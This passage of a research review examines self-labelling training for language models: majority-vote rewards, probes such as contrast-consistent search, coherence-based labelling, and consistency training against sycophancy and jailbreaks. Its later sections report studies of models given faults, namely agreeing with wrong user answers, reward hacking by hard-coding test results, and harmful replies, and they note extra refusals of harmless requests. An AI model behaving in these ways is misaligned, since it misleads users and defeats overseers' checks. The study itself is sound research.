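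If those rates held in the two-answer example, the right answer would win a large vote whenever it started above about 38%, instead of 50%. The model would now usually settle on the right answer to the question that started at 45%, but it would still settle on the wrong answer to a question that started at 30%. Even an unreliable check can therefore correct many answers, as long as right attempts pass it more often than wrong ones.

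An ordinary majority vote lacks this dependence on the truth. If the right and wrong answers swapped places while the model's probabilities stayed the same, a majority-vote reward would go to the same attempts. The truth influences training only through the answers the model already favours. The output of a correct program, by contrast, depends on the numbers in the problem and not on how popular an answer is. For a neighbouring problem with different numbers, the program gives a different result, and the extra votes go to a different answer. When a right answer wins because of such a check, its win is less a matter of luck, because the same method would tend to pick the right answer to the neighbouring problem too.

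This holds only for errors that the check can detect. Liao and colleagues attribute much of their gain to catching arithmetic slips in long calculations. If the model has misread the problem, the verifier may build the same misreading into its program, and running it will confirm the wrong answer. On such problems, wrong attempts pass as easily as right ones, and the checked vote is no better than an ordinary one.

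A model can check its own solutions, without a separate program, if checking is much easier than solving. He et al. trained small Qwen models on 4,000 puzzles that ask for a sum reaching a target number, and had each model judge its own solutions. The rewards became less accurate at around 200 updates, as the model began to exploit its own judgements, but they then recovered, and the model's accuracy on new puzzles kept improving. This training set was far larger than the sets of 32 and 128 problems on which the majority vote had stayed stable.

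Many factual questions can't be checked by calculation. A model that wrongly answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia will probably also mark that answer correct when asked to check it. A useful check would require looking the answer up, and the trained answer would then be about as reliable as the source.

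## When a model's own labels make it more accurate

When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers, those answers became more accurate. The share of MATH-500 questions on which the most frequent of 64 answers was right rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. Training on the majority answer to a single question can, at best, teach a model to give that answer every time. If training had done only this for each question, the share would not have changed.

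Wilson, Huang and Huang give the best explanation so far in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step takes a batch of questions (256 in their experiments), works out how each question's rewards would change the model's parameters, and adds these changes together into one update. A question's own change barely affects the model's answers to it, so a wrong self-label does little harm to its own question. The harm depends on the sum of the changes from all the wrong labels in the batch.

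### How errors cancel

A push consists of one number for each parameter, so it has a length and a direction, like an arrow on a map but in billions of dimensions. When the vote on a question is right, the push is exactly what an answer key would have produced. The two kinds of update therefore differ only because of the questions where the vote is wrong. Wilson and colleagues write the update from the votes as

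$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{key}} + E_{\perp},$$

where $G_{\text{key}}$ is the update from an answer key. The number $\beta$ is the *shrinkage*, the fraction of the correct update that the votes fail to deliver. $E_{\perp}$ is the part of the update at right angles to the correct one, and its length relative to $G_{\text{key}}$ is the *misdirection*. Shrinkage does little damage, because it is roughly like taking smaller steps, and more training can make up for it. Misdirection takes the model somewhere else.

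Suppose a batch has 100 questions and each correct label pushes the model one step north. The vote is wrong on 36 questions, and each wrong label pushes the model one step sideways instead. With billions of dimensions, all 36 sideways pushes can be at right angles to one another, in which case they add up to √36 = 6 steps by Pythagoras. The update then goes 64 steps north and 6 sideways, so the shrinkage is 36% and the misdirection is 0.06. If all 36 sideways pushes are in the same direction, they add up to 36 steps, and the misdirection is 0.36.

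| | 100 questions, 36 wrong labels | 10,000 questions, 3,600 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Steps north | 64 | 6,400 |
| Steps sideways if the errors are unrelated | 6 (5° off course) | 60 (0.5° off course) |
| Steps sideways if the errors share a direction | 36 (29° off course) | 3,600 (29° off course) |

A larger batch almost eliminates the effect of unrelated errors, even though the proportion of wrong labels stays the same, but it doesn't reduce the effect of shared errors.

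In practice, most of each correct push is also specific to its question. The researchers measured how well pushes from different questions line up, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between correct pushes was 0.022 on questions where the vote was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. Between the errors it was at most 0.0004, about the same as for rewards drawn at random. When the pushes are added together, the part that correct pushes share grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the rest grows only with its square root. With a cosine of 0.022, the shared part is the larger one beyond about 50 questions. A plausible reason that correct pushes line up better than errors is that careful working helps on many problems, while mistakes happen in many different ways.

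Wilson and colleagues deliberately corrupted correct labels to separate the effect of how many errors there are from that of how they are related. When they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, the expected update kept its direction. In theory, reversing a fraction $\varepsilon$ at random multiplies the expected update by $1-2\varepsilon$, so it should shrink to 60% of its length. They then reversed the same fraction by a rule, taking the reward from the longest correct answers and giving it to the shortest wrong ones. These errors all favor shorter answers, so they add up instead of cancelling. The cosine with the correct update fell to 0.29, and with about 30% of rewards reversed it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

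### Votes compared with an answer key

If this account is right, an update from majority votes should point the same way as one from an answer key. Comparing the two directly would be misleading, because even two answer-key updates differ when they come from different questions, so the researchers split each set of questions in half. On five models from the Qwen and Llama families, answer-key updates from the two halves had a cosine of between 0.37 and 0.84. Replacing one of them with a majority-vote update changed the cosine by less than 0.04 on every model. After correcting for noise from sampling questions, the researchers estimated the cosine between the two kinds of update at 0.997 to 1.013. An estimate can exceed 1 even though a true cosine can't. The least certain of these estimates is compatible with a true value of 0.92, or an angle of 23°.

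These comparisons leave out questions on which the model's 16 attempts were all right or all wrong (92 of 256 for Qwen3-4B-Base). An answer key adds nothing to the update on such questions, because no attempt scores higher than another, but a vote often does. Including them raised the misdirection in that batch from 0.43 to 0.75. By a rough calculation, this moves the update from about 22° off course to about 28°. The noise-corrected cosine was still 0.985, so a larger batch should reduce this error too.

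The most direct evidence against the freezing view comes from questions with wrong votes. The first batch had 76 of these, apparently counting only questions that the model got right at least once. The combined update raised the expected reward under the answer key on an estimated 82% of them (about 62), based on slopes and assuming a very small step. Nearly all of the helpful push on a typical question came from the other questions in the batch, and it was as large as when those questions had correct labels.

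Majority votes also improved on problems outside the training set. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of training on votes about other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66 (20%). Because votes vary by chance, Wilson and colleagues also split the trained model's samples into two halves and found that 4 of 55 majority answers that were wrong in one half (7%) were right in the other. The rate after training is almost three times as high, though the difference is borderline with such small counts. Only 3 of the 68 majority answers that were right before training became wrong, which makes a real improvement more plausible.

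### Where an answer key still wins

Wilson and colleagues used all 500 MATH-500 problems to compare 20 steps of training on votes with 20 steps on an answer key. Both runs used the same training problems in the same order.

| | Gain from votes | Gain from an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Accuracy of the majority among 64 answers | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

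Training on the votes produced 90% of the answer key's gain in single-answer accuracy, but only about a quarter of its gain in majority-answer accuracy. Making a model favour its most common answer more strongly can raise single-answer accuracy but not majority-answer accuracy. The freezing view therefore describes most of what happened with this model, although it is wrong in principle. Some of the single-answer gain may also come from better formatting, since the share of replies with a readable final answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps of the answer-key run. Qwen models are also known to improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness.

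The same base model did worse in another comparison. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained it on 14,000 problems from DAPO, the competition set on which an earlier model had collapsed. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 38.0% to 42.2% when it was trained on ordinary majority votes, and to 51.4% when it was trained on an answer key. They found that the majority was seldom right when few attempts agreed on it. Their method weights every answer according to its share of the votes, and penalises all the attempts when no answer gets enough votes. It scored 51.0% without an answer key, so ordinary voting had failed to use much of the information in the model's answers.

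Training with an answer key ends up ahead of training on votes, perhaps partly because errors in the vote-based updates build up over time, even if each update points roughly the right way. Over nine steps of training on votes, the errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, far below the 0.40 for correct updates but above the 0.001 for random rewards. The average reward also exceeded true accuracy by a growing margin, from 0.09 at the start of the run to 0.15 at the end.

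The run lasted only 26 steps, whereas the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw on DAPO came after hundreds of updates. The cancelling of errors therefore explains early gains better than it predicts the outcome of long training. Their remedy of keeping the original model's labels fixed also has a drawback. By step 20, fixed labels were almost as accurate as fresh votes but delivered only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for fresh votes.

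### A consistency test that any pattern can pass

Wilson and colleagues' evidence comes from mathematics, where mistakes tend to be unrelated to one another. Consistency alone does not guarantee that the pattern shared across questions is truth. An earlier method for finding what a model knows led to a proof of this.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search. It leaves the model unchanged and trains only a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal signals. For the question "Are cats mammals?", the model reads the question once followed by "Yes" and once followed by "No". From the signals for each version, the probe computes a probability that the version is true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises

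$$L = \big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+,\,p^-\}^2,$$

averaged over many questions. The first term is low when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe could satisfy it by always answering 50%, so the second term asks for one of the two probabilities to be close to zero. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.01. With 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25, and with 0.9 and 0.9 it is 1.45.

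The probes are trained without correct answers. Averaged over ten data sets and five models, they were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one label. Probes trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. The accuracy of the probes trained without them varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt as the models' accuracy did. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not.

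Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes/no feature of a question can satisfy the loss, although Burns and colleagues had reasoned that few features other than truth would. For example, $p^+$ could be 1 and $p^-$ could be 0 when the question has an odd number of letters, and the reverse when it has an even number. The two then always add up to one, and one of them is zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. The same works for any other way of assigning yes or no to the questions.

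They also proved a version for imperfect probes. Start with any probe and any list of desired answers. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the list, replace both probabilities with one minus themselves, so that 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9. The new probe gives exactly the desired answers, at the same loss. (This holds for a slightly corrected loss, because the original favours low probabilities.)

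The proofs don't show that a search will find such a probe. A simple probe can only use features that the model represents, and a model may have no internal signal for an odd number of letters. But the loss doesn't favor truth over the other features the model represents, and the search tends to find whichever feature is most prominent.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews that a probe had to classify as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, classified the reviews well without these words, but adding them reduced accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two standard methods for finding the main pattern in data, which use no consistency loss, failed in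 the same way. One of them had also done nearly as well as contrast-consistent search in the original experiments, so the consistency loss may have contributed little even when contrast-consistent search worked.

Later work has tried to make the search more likely to find truth. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, grouped similar internal signals and adjusted each group separately, which should remove features such as "Banana" before the search begins. A more ambitious approach replaces the probe's loss by using the model itself to measure which labels belong together.

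### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their method Internal Coherence Maximization. It starts with a set of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and searches for the set $D$ of true/false labels with the highest score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled claims}) \;-\; I(D).$$

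The first part is *mutual predictability*. The model reads all the other claims with their labels and assigns a probability to the label $y_i$ of claim $x_i$. The sum is high when every label is easy to guess from the rest. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to one arithmetic problem as true. The weight $\alpha$ is usually 50, so one contradictory pair, which the formula counts twice, lowers the score only as much as a 4% fall in the probability of a single label. This small penalty is presumably why the search also has to repair contradictions directly.

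The search begins with about eight randomly labelled claims. It repeatedly picks a claim, assigns the label that the model considers most likely, fixes any contradictions and checks the score. It keeps changes that raise the score. Occasionally, mostly early on, it also keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with a bad start. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels or show it the labelled claims as examples.

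Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labellings. One combines honesty with hacking, another combines lying with correct code, and neither fits a single idea of harmlessness. The other two are the right labelling and its reverse, which are equally consistent. The right one scores higher only because the model learned from ordinary text what "harmless" means. The loss used in contrast-consistent search can't distinguish these two labellings. Burns and colleagues outline a way to tell them apart without labels, using statements joined by "and", but for simplicity they reported whichever direction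 scored better.

The results were much better than those of the earlier method. The table gives accuracy on test questions for Llama models.

| | Contrast-consistent search | Internal Coherence Maximization | Training on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question right? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
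| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Which blog post did a man write? | – | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

On the third task, self-labels did better than human labels, but each human label used in training came from only one person, while the test used the majority view of four. On the blog posts, five human annotators were accurate about 60% of the time, so the model could recognise something that most people can't. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Scored by another Anthropic model, it matched on average a version trained on human labels, doing better in conversation and worse in mathematics and coding.

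In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that these gains are possible without outside labels because the pretrained model has already learned from a vast amount of text how answers go together. In their example, someone chooses a sauce for burgers and a sauce for chips. Mayonnaise has a probability of 30% for each, less than mustard on burgers (35%) or ketchup on chips (35%). But people who put mayonnaise on one always put it on the other, so mayonnaise on both has a probability of 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips. Picking the most likely sauce for each food separately therefore never selects mayonnaise, but picking the most likely pair does. Likewise, when a model labels a set of questions together, the most likely answer to a single question can be rejected if it fits badly with the other answers.

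They also prove a lower bound on accuracy for a version that includes some correct labels. The bound rises with the probability the pretrained model assigns to the whole set of correct answers, so the method should work best where those answers already fit what the model has learned.

### Failures and new tests

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make their method fail. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The model's labels were no more accurate than guessing, because nothing in the model connected a poem's quality with the sun. On the task of comparing replies, when they removed the check for contradictions, the search almost always gave every claim the same label.

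Newer tests make the successes less impressive. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between its unaided accuracy and its accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. A simple procedure that removed contradictions from the model's predictions and fed them back as examples closed 83–100%. The original benchmarks therefore mostly tested whether a method could show the model what the task was. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels added roughly ten points, while the simple self-labelling methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed.

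They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA test. Its consistency rule required all the wrong answers to a question to share one label and all the right answers to share the other, so the rule used the correct answers. If the method correctly labelled one obviously wrong answer, the rule helped it label harder answers to the same question correctly too. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong, so without this leak, a score of 90.9% would be good evidence that the method can resist popular misconceptions. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on the task of comparing replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. The original researchers confirmed that the settings were right.

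In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested self-labelling methods on data with a prominent feature other than truth. They didn't run Internal Coherence Maximization, which takes a lot of compute, but included a method that takes less, feeding predictions back as examples. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy when a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. Most lost less than five points when the feature was extra punctuation, and less than two when it was a change of tense.

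A more realistic test used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The researchers asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. So did a probe trained on correct answers to an easier task, comparing numbers. The feedback procedure did better on online comments, where only it clearly followed an instruction to look for sexually explicit content instead of general toxicity. Most of these tests used a fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which had to answer without reasoning first, so larger models might do better. Canavan and colleagues also tried Laurito and colleagues' adjustment on some of the data, and it didn't change Canavan and colleagues' conclusions.

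### The strongest shared pattern

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that a search for coherence might end in a coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that most such falsehoods conflict with the rest of what a pretrained model has learned and so score poorly. That seems right for conspiracy theories but less so for common mistakes, because the training text repeats them. The political statements show that the competing pattern needn't be a belief about the subject at all.

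These methods work differently, but their success depends on the same condition. A model's own labels make it more accurate when truth is the strongest pattern across many questions, and mislead it when a shared misconception or some other prominent feature is stronger. The share of wrong labels matters less than whether the wrong labels have something in common.

Suppose a model trains on its own votes about hundreds of capital cities. If its mistakes are unrelated, such as confusing two small countries or misremembering a name, they will largely cancel out. The model will get better at recalling capitals in general, and some countries with a wrong majority answer will end up with a right one. But if the model tends to name the best-known city, it will mostly vote for Sydney, Istanbul and Rio de Janeiro, and all three errors will train it further toward naming the best-known city. Adding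 more countries to the batch won't help. Either way, the model will answer "Paris" for France, but in the second case it would be right only because the best-known city happens to be the capital, so the answer wouldn't be modally safe.

When errors are unrelated, the outcome also depends less on the particular training run, because another batch of questions would push the model in much the same direction. Two of Wilson and colleagues' vote-trained runs differed only in their random seeds. After ten steps, their majority answers were right on 54.5% and 53.7% of the hardest problems, though not necessarily the same ones. Shared errors also recur from run to run, so repeating the training wouldn't reveal them. A few correct labels for countries such as Australia and Turkey would reveal them, and Wilson and colleagues expect an answer key to help most where the same error recurs across many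 questions.

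## Training a model to ignore what the user suggests

The user's opinion is another feature that can make many answers wrong at once. A model that names Canberra as the capital of Australia may switch to Sydney if the question ends with "I think it's Sydney". The natural way to reduce such sycophancy with consistency training is to train the model to give the same answer with and without the suggestion. Researchers have mostly used the model's own answer to the question without the suggestion as the target for both versions.

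### Copying the clean answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced this method and applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question as it stands (the clean prompt). In half of the examples it reasons step by step first.
2. The researchers add a cue, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. They pick the suggested option at random, so it is sometimes right.
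3. They fine-tune the model to give its clean response, including any reasoning, to the prompt with the cue.

At no point does anyone check whether the clean response is correct.

Chua and colleagues measured a cue's effect by how much it increased the rate at which the model chose the wrong answer it pointed to. On 600 questions from benchmarks they had not used in training, a user's suggestion had an effect of 23 points before training and 3 points afterwards. In a control, training the model on its own responses to prompts without cues reduced the effect to 16 points, so about two thirds of the full reduction came from pairing those responses with prompts that contained cues.

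The training also helped against most of eight kinds of cue it had not included. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model abandoned 50% of its right answers before the training and 17% after it. But the effect of a written argument for a wrong answer fell only from 67 points to 59. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model copies faulty steps from such an argument, whereas most of the other cues only draw it towards an option.

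It is possible to say exactly what this training aims at. For one question, let $P$ be the original model's probabilities for its possible responses to the clean prompt, and $Q$ the trained model's probabilities when the cue is present. The training loss, averaged over clean responses, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[-\log Q(y)\big] = H(P) + D(P\,\|\,Q).$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy of $P$, a measure of how varied the clean responses are, and training cannot change it. $D$ is the same KL divergence as in the BERT experiment, so the loss is lowest when $Q$ equals $P$. If the original model says Canberra in 60% of its clean responses and Sydney in 40%, the trained model should ideally give the same 60–40 mixture when the cue is present. A majority-vote reward would push Canberra's share towards 100%.

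This training removes one source of luck, because the model's right answers no longer depend on whether the user happened to say something misleading. But an answer that was right only 60% of the time without a suggestion is still right only 60% of the time, and a mistake that the model always makes becomes harder to correct. If the model names Sydney as the capital of Australia when the user suggests nothing, the training target is still Sydney when the user suggests Canberra. With four options and suggestions picked at random, the suggestion is correct in about a quarter of the examples built on such a question.

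Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly when users suggest no answer. If users suggest wrong answers, it adopts them on 15 of those 70, and its score falls to 55. If they suggest right answers, it adopts them on 12 of the 30 questions it would have got wrong, and its score rises to 82. Perfect training makes it answer as though nobody had suggested anything, so it scores 70 in both cases.

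| | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong suggestions | 55 | 70 |
| Right suggestions | 82 | 70 |

In this example, the training lowers accuracy on questions with suggestions if more than about 56% of the suggestions are right. Chua and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions, as did most later studies, so their tests could not reveal this loss.

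### Matching internal signals

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, proposed activation consistency training, which works on what happens inside the model before it starts to reply. A language model processes a prompt in layers. Each layer reads a running internal signal, called the residual stream, and adds to it. The method trains the model so that this signal is the same with the cue as without it:

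$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\,\big\|h_{t,\ell}(\text{cued prompt}) - h^{0}_{t,\ell}(\text{clean prompt})\big\|^2.$$

Here $h_{t,\ell}$ is the signal at position $t$ in the text and layer $\ell$, and $h^0$ is the signal in the original model, which stays fixed. If the prompt is "I like answer A, but what do you think? What is 2 + 2?", the loss covers only the part after the cue, because both prompts end with that text. Matching the signals at every position made training unstable.

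A preliminary test without training suggested the idea could work. Irpan and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on prompts with cues while overwriting its internal signals with those from the same prompts without the cues. The model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the overwriting.

They compared the two methods on several models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large commercial model, with its extended reasoning switched off. The training questions came from the same benchmarks that Chua and colleagues had used. They tested the models on MMLU, a broad set of four-option exam questions, once with a user suggesting a wrong answer and once without.

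| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Avoided the user's wrong answer | Accuracy on plain questions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Activation consistency training | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Bias-augmented consistency training | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers | 81.4% | 66.4% |

The gains on Gemini were small. Activation training improved resistance to suggestions by less than the margin of error and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Bias-augmented training improved resistance by 3.2 points and lowered accuracy by 1.2, though that drop may be due to chance. The model would have given some of the wrong answers that matched the user's even without a suggestion. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the suggestion itself accounted for about 11 points before training, about 9 after activation training, and about 7 after bias-augmented training.

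Open models, which started out more sycophantic, improved more. Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer 67.8% of the time before training and about 80% after either method. Its accuracy on plain questions rose by one or two points. These figures come from the best of several training runs for each method.

In the last row of the table, the clean answers used as targets came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, instead of from Gemini itself. Accuracy on plain questions fell by 24 points, although the training was not meant to affect plain questions. Differences in style or format may explain part of the drop, but it fits the view that the model takes on the reliability of whatever supplied its targets.

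Irpan and colleagues also used both methods against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Bias-augmented training cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous.

The two methods change a model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, bias-augmented training made the model's responses to the two prompts more alike but moved its internal signals for them further apart. Gautam, Shah and colleagues later added two methods that match other internal signals, such as how strongly the model attends to each part of the text. All three signal-matching methods changed the model in nearly the same direction, while bias-augmented training changed it in an unrelated or even opposite one.

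They also found that training a model to respond well to one kind of cue can make it respond badly to another. Training Gemma 3 27B to stay calm and keep helping after repeated rejection made it worse at refusing jailbreaks. The model had learned a general response to pressure, but the right response depends on what the user wants.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the output method. The model being trained writes its own response to the prompt with the cue. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, then scores each word of that response by how likely the copy would have been to write it. Averaged over three models, this training reduced the share of answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for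 ordinary bias-augmented training. It also largely avoided damage to other abilities, whereas the ordinary method lowered MATH-500 scores by 28 points in the worst case.

Han and colleagues attribute the improvement to training the model on text it would produce. In the notation above, their method reduces $D(Q\|P)$ instead of $D(P\|Q)$, but the ideal outcome is still a model that copies the clean answers, including the wrong ones.

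### Models trained to be flawed

All of these experiments started with models that behaved fairly well when nobody made a suggestion. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume this, and that the same training could make a model consistently unsafe. For jailbreaks, they kept only requests that the model had refused in their plain form. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately started with models that behaved badly.

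Africa and Mani, at the UK AI Security Institute, fine-tuned copies of seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so that each copy had one of four faults. With repeats, this produced 108 flawed models. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, in 602 runs, and compared each model's fault before and after.

Five of the seven methods train the model on labels it produces itself. The first has the model write three answers and keeps the one it is most confident in. The second has a separate program choose among answers produced in different ways, and the third keeps only answers that stay the same when the model replies in a different format. The fourth has the model revise its own draft, and the fifth has it grade its own answer. The other two methods are versions of activation training and bias-augmented training.

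Africa and Mani produced the sycophancy fault by fine-tuning each model on about 20 examples in which a user proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The model then tended to confirm users' answers whether or not they were right. If a user said that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 was 8, when it is 6, the model would usually agree.

When the user is right, the model's "yes" is right only by luck, as with the model that said yes to every question about an X-ray.

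The table gives the average change in how often each fault appeared, in percentage points. For the five self-label methods, it gives the lowest and highest averages. It leaves out the largest models, which had fewer runs.

| Fault | Average rate before | Self-label methods | Activation training | Bias-augmented training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong divisor | 77.6% | −1.7 to +7.8 | +18.8 | +10.0 |
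| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −27.7 to −1.5 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Harmful replies after training on bad financial advice | 18.0% | −5.3 to +0.2 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions ambience | 40.3% | −3.9 to +2.5 | +9.5 | −13.2 |

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test results instead of computing them. Activation training and bias-augmented training both reduced it sharply, in 39 of 40 runs. But only 43 of all 174 runs on the divisor problems (25%) reduced agreement with wrong answers. Activation training increased this agreement, and the increase is unlikely to be chance, since only 2 of 20 runs reduced it. Agreement also rose under bias-augmented training, but 7 of 20 runs reduced it, so that increase could well be chance.

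The largest changes call for caution. After activation and bias-augmented training, the models scored only 28.2% and 25.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the self-label methods scored about 52%, although another breakdown of the same number of runs implies an average nearer 33%. A model that scores this close to chance may stop reward hacking because it has lost most of its general ability. The judge that scored the divisor replies could choose only "agreed" or "corrected", so it had to count even a confused reply as one or the other.

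Africa and Mani also used a slightly different version of the bias-augmented method from Chua and colleagues. Chua and colleagues had trained on complete clean responses, while Africa and Mani matched the model's next-word probabilities over the text that the two prompts shared at the end. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about the original method than readers might assume from the shared name.

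### Stable faults and brittle faults

Africa and Mani's explanation is that consistency training reinforces whatever a model already does reliably and weakens what it does erratically. Agreeing with the user is simple and works the same way in every conversation. In their experiments, sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of praise and confirmation, while reward hacking took many forms, such as repeating a question to inflate a count or trying to guess the test cases.

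To check this, they compared the replies of an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model to the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This result is suggestive, but it measures how much two models differ, whereas the explanation is about how much one model varies when its prompt or sampling changes.

In the largest models, with 70 billion parameters, the self-label methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the fault stable. This explanation is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. A stronger test would measure a fault's stability first and then predict whether training will strengthen it.

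They also explain mathematically how selecting among answers could strengthen a fault. Suppose half of a model's answers are confident and half are hesitant, and 80% of the confident answers and 40% of the hesitant ones agree with the user. A random answer then agrees 60% of the time. If the model writes three answers and keeps a confident one whenever it can, it keeps a hesitant one only when all three are hesitant, which happens one time in eight. The selected answer agrees $\tfrac{7}{8}\times 80\% + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 40\% = 75\%$ of the time, so training on it teaches the model to agree more. If hesitant answers were more likely to agree, selection would reduce the fault instead.

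Africa and Mani prove this for any score that rises or falls steadily with the fault. But when they measured the relation, the fault rate mostly differed by less than ten points between high-scoring and low-scoring answers, so selection of this kind should have little effect. They conclude that the main cause is probably the change in the overall style and content of the training text when a model trains on its own output.

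A control experiment only partly supports that conclusion. Africa and Mani trained models on a single answer to each prompt, produced by always taking the most probable next word, with no selection among answers. This plain self-training reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, about as much as some of the consistency methods. But it left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7 points), while four of the five self-label methods raised it by 4.2 to 7.8 points. Africa and Mani infer that choosing or revising answers makes sycophancy worse, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly flat relation between score and fault. The comparison is also weak, because only one method differed significantly from plain self-training on matched runs, and most of the others drew their answers at random instead of always taking the most probable word.

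The increase also depended heavily on the model. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no training as an assistant, the self-label methods raised agreement with wrong divisors by an average of 19.8 points. In the instruction-tuned version, which Meta had trained to follow requests as an assistant, the average change was −0.2 points, even though both versions had been given the same fault. The average over all five small and medium models was about 4.1 points. If these figures describe the same runs, agreement rose by only about 0.3 points on average in the other three models, so the base model accounts for nearly all of the increase. The count of 43 runs in 174 can still be accurate, because a run with no change counts as one that failed to reduce the fault.

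Most people use instruction-tuned models, so the base model result is mainly a warning to developers who apply consistency training early, before other training has dealt with sycophancy. Africa and Mani recommend fixing such stable faults before consistency training and testing again afterwards.

They think Irpan and colleagues got the opposite result because Gemini and Gemma usually gave good answers to clean prompts, so copying those answers spread good behaviour. The flawed models were already sycophantic, and copying their clean answers spread the fault because those answers often contained it. The method extends a model's clean behaviour to more prompts, whatever that behaviour is, which is the same limitation it has with factual errors.

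The explanation fits the self-label methods better than the other two. In Africa and Mani's example pair of prompts, the clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. It contains no user's answer to agree with, so a model that can do the arithmetic should give the right target. The increase under activation and bias-augmented training may therefore have more to do with the general damage seen in the MMLU scores than with copying a sycophantic answer.

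### When the cue no longer shows

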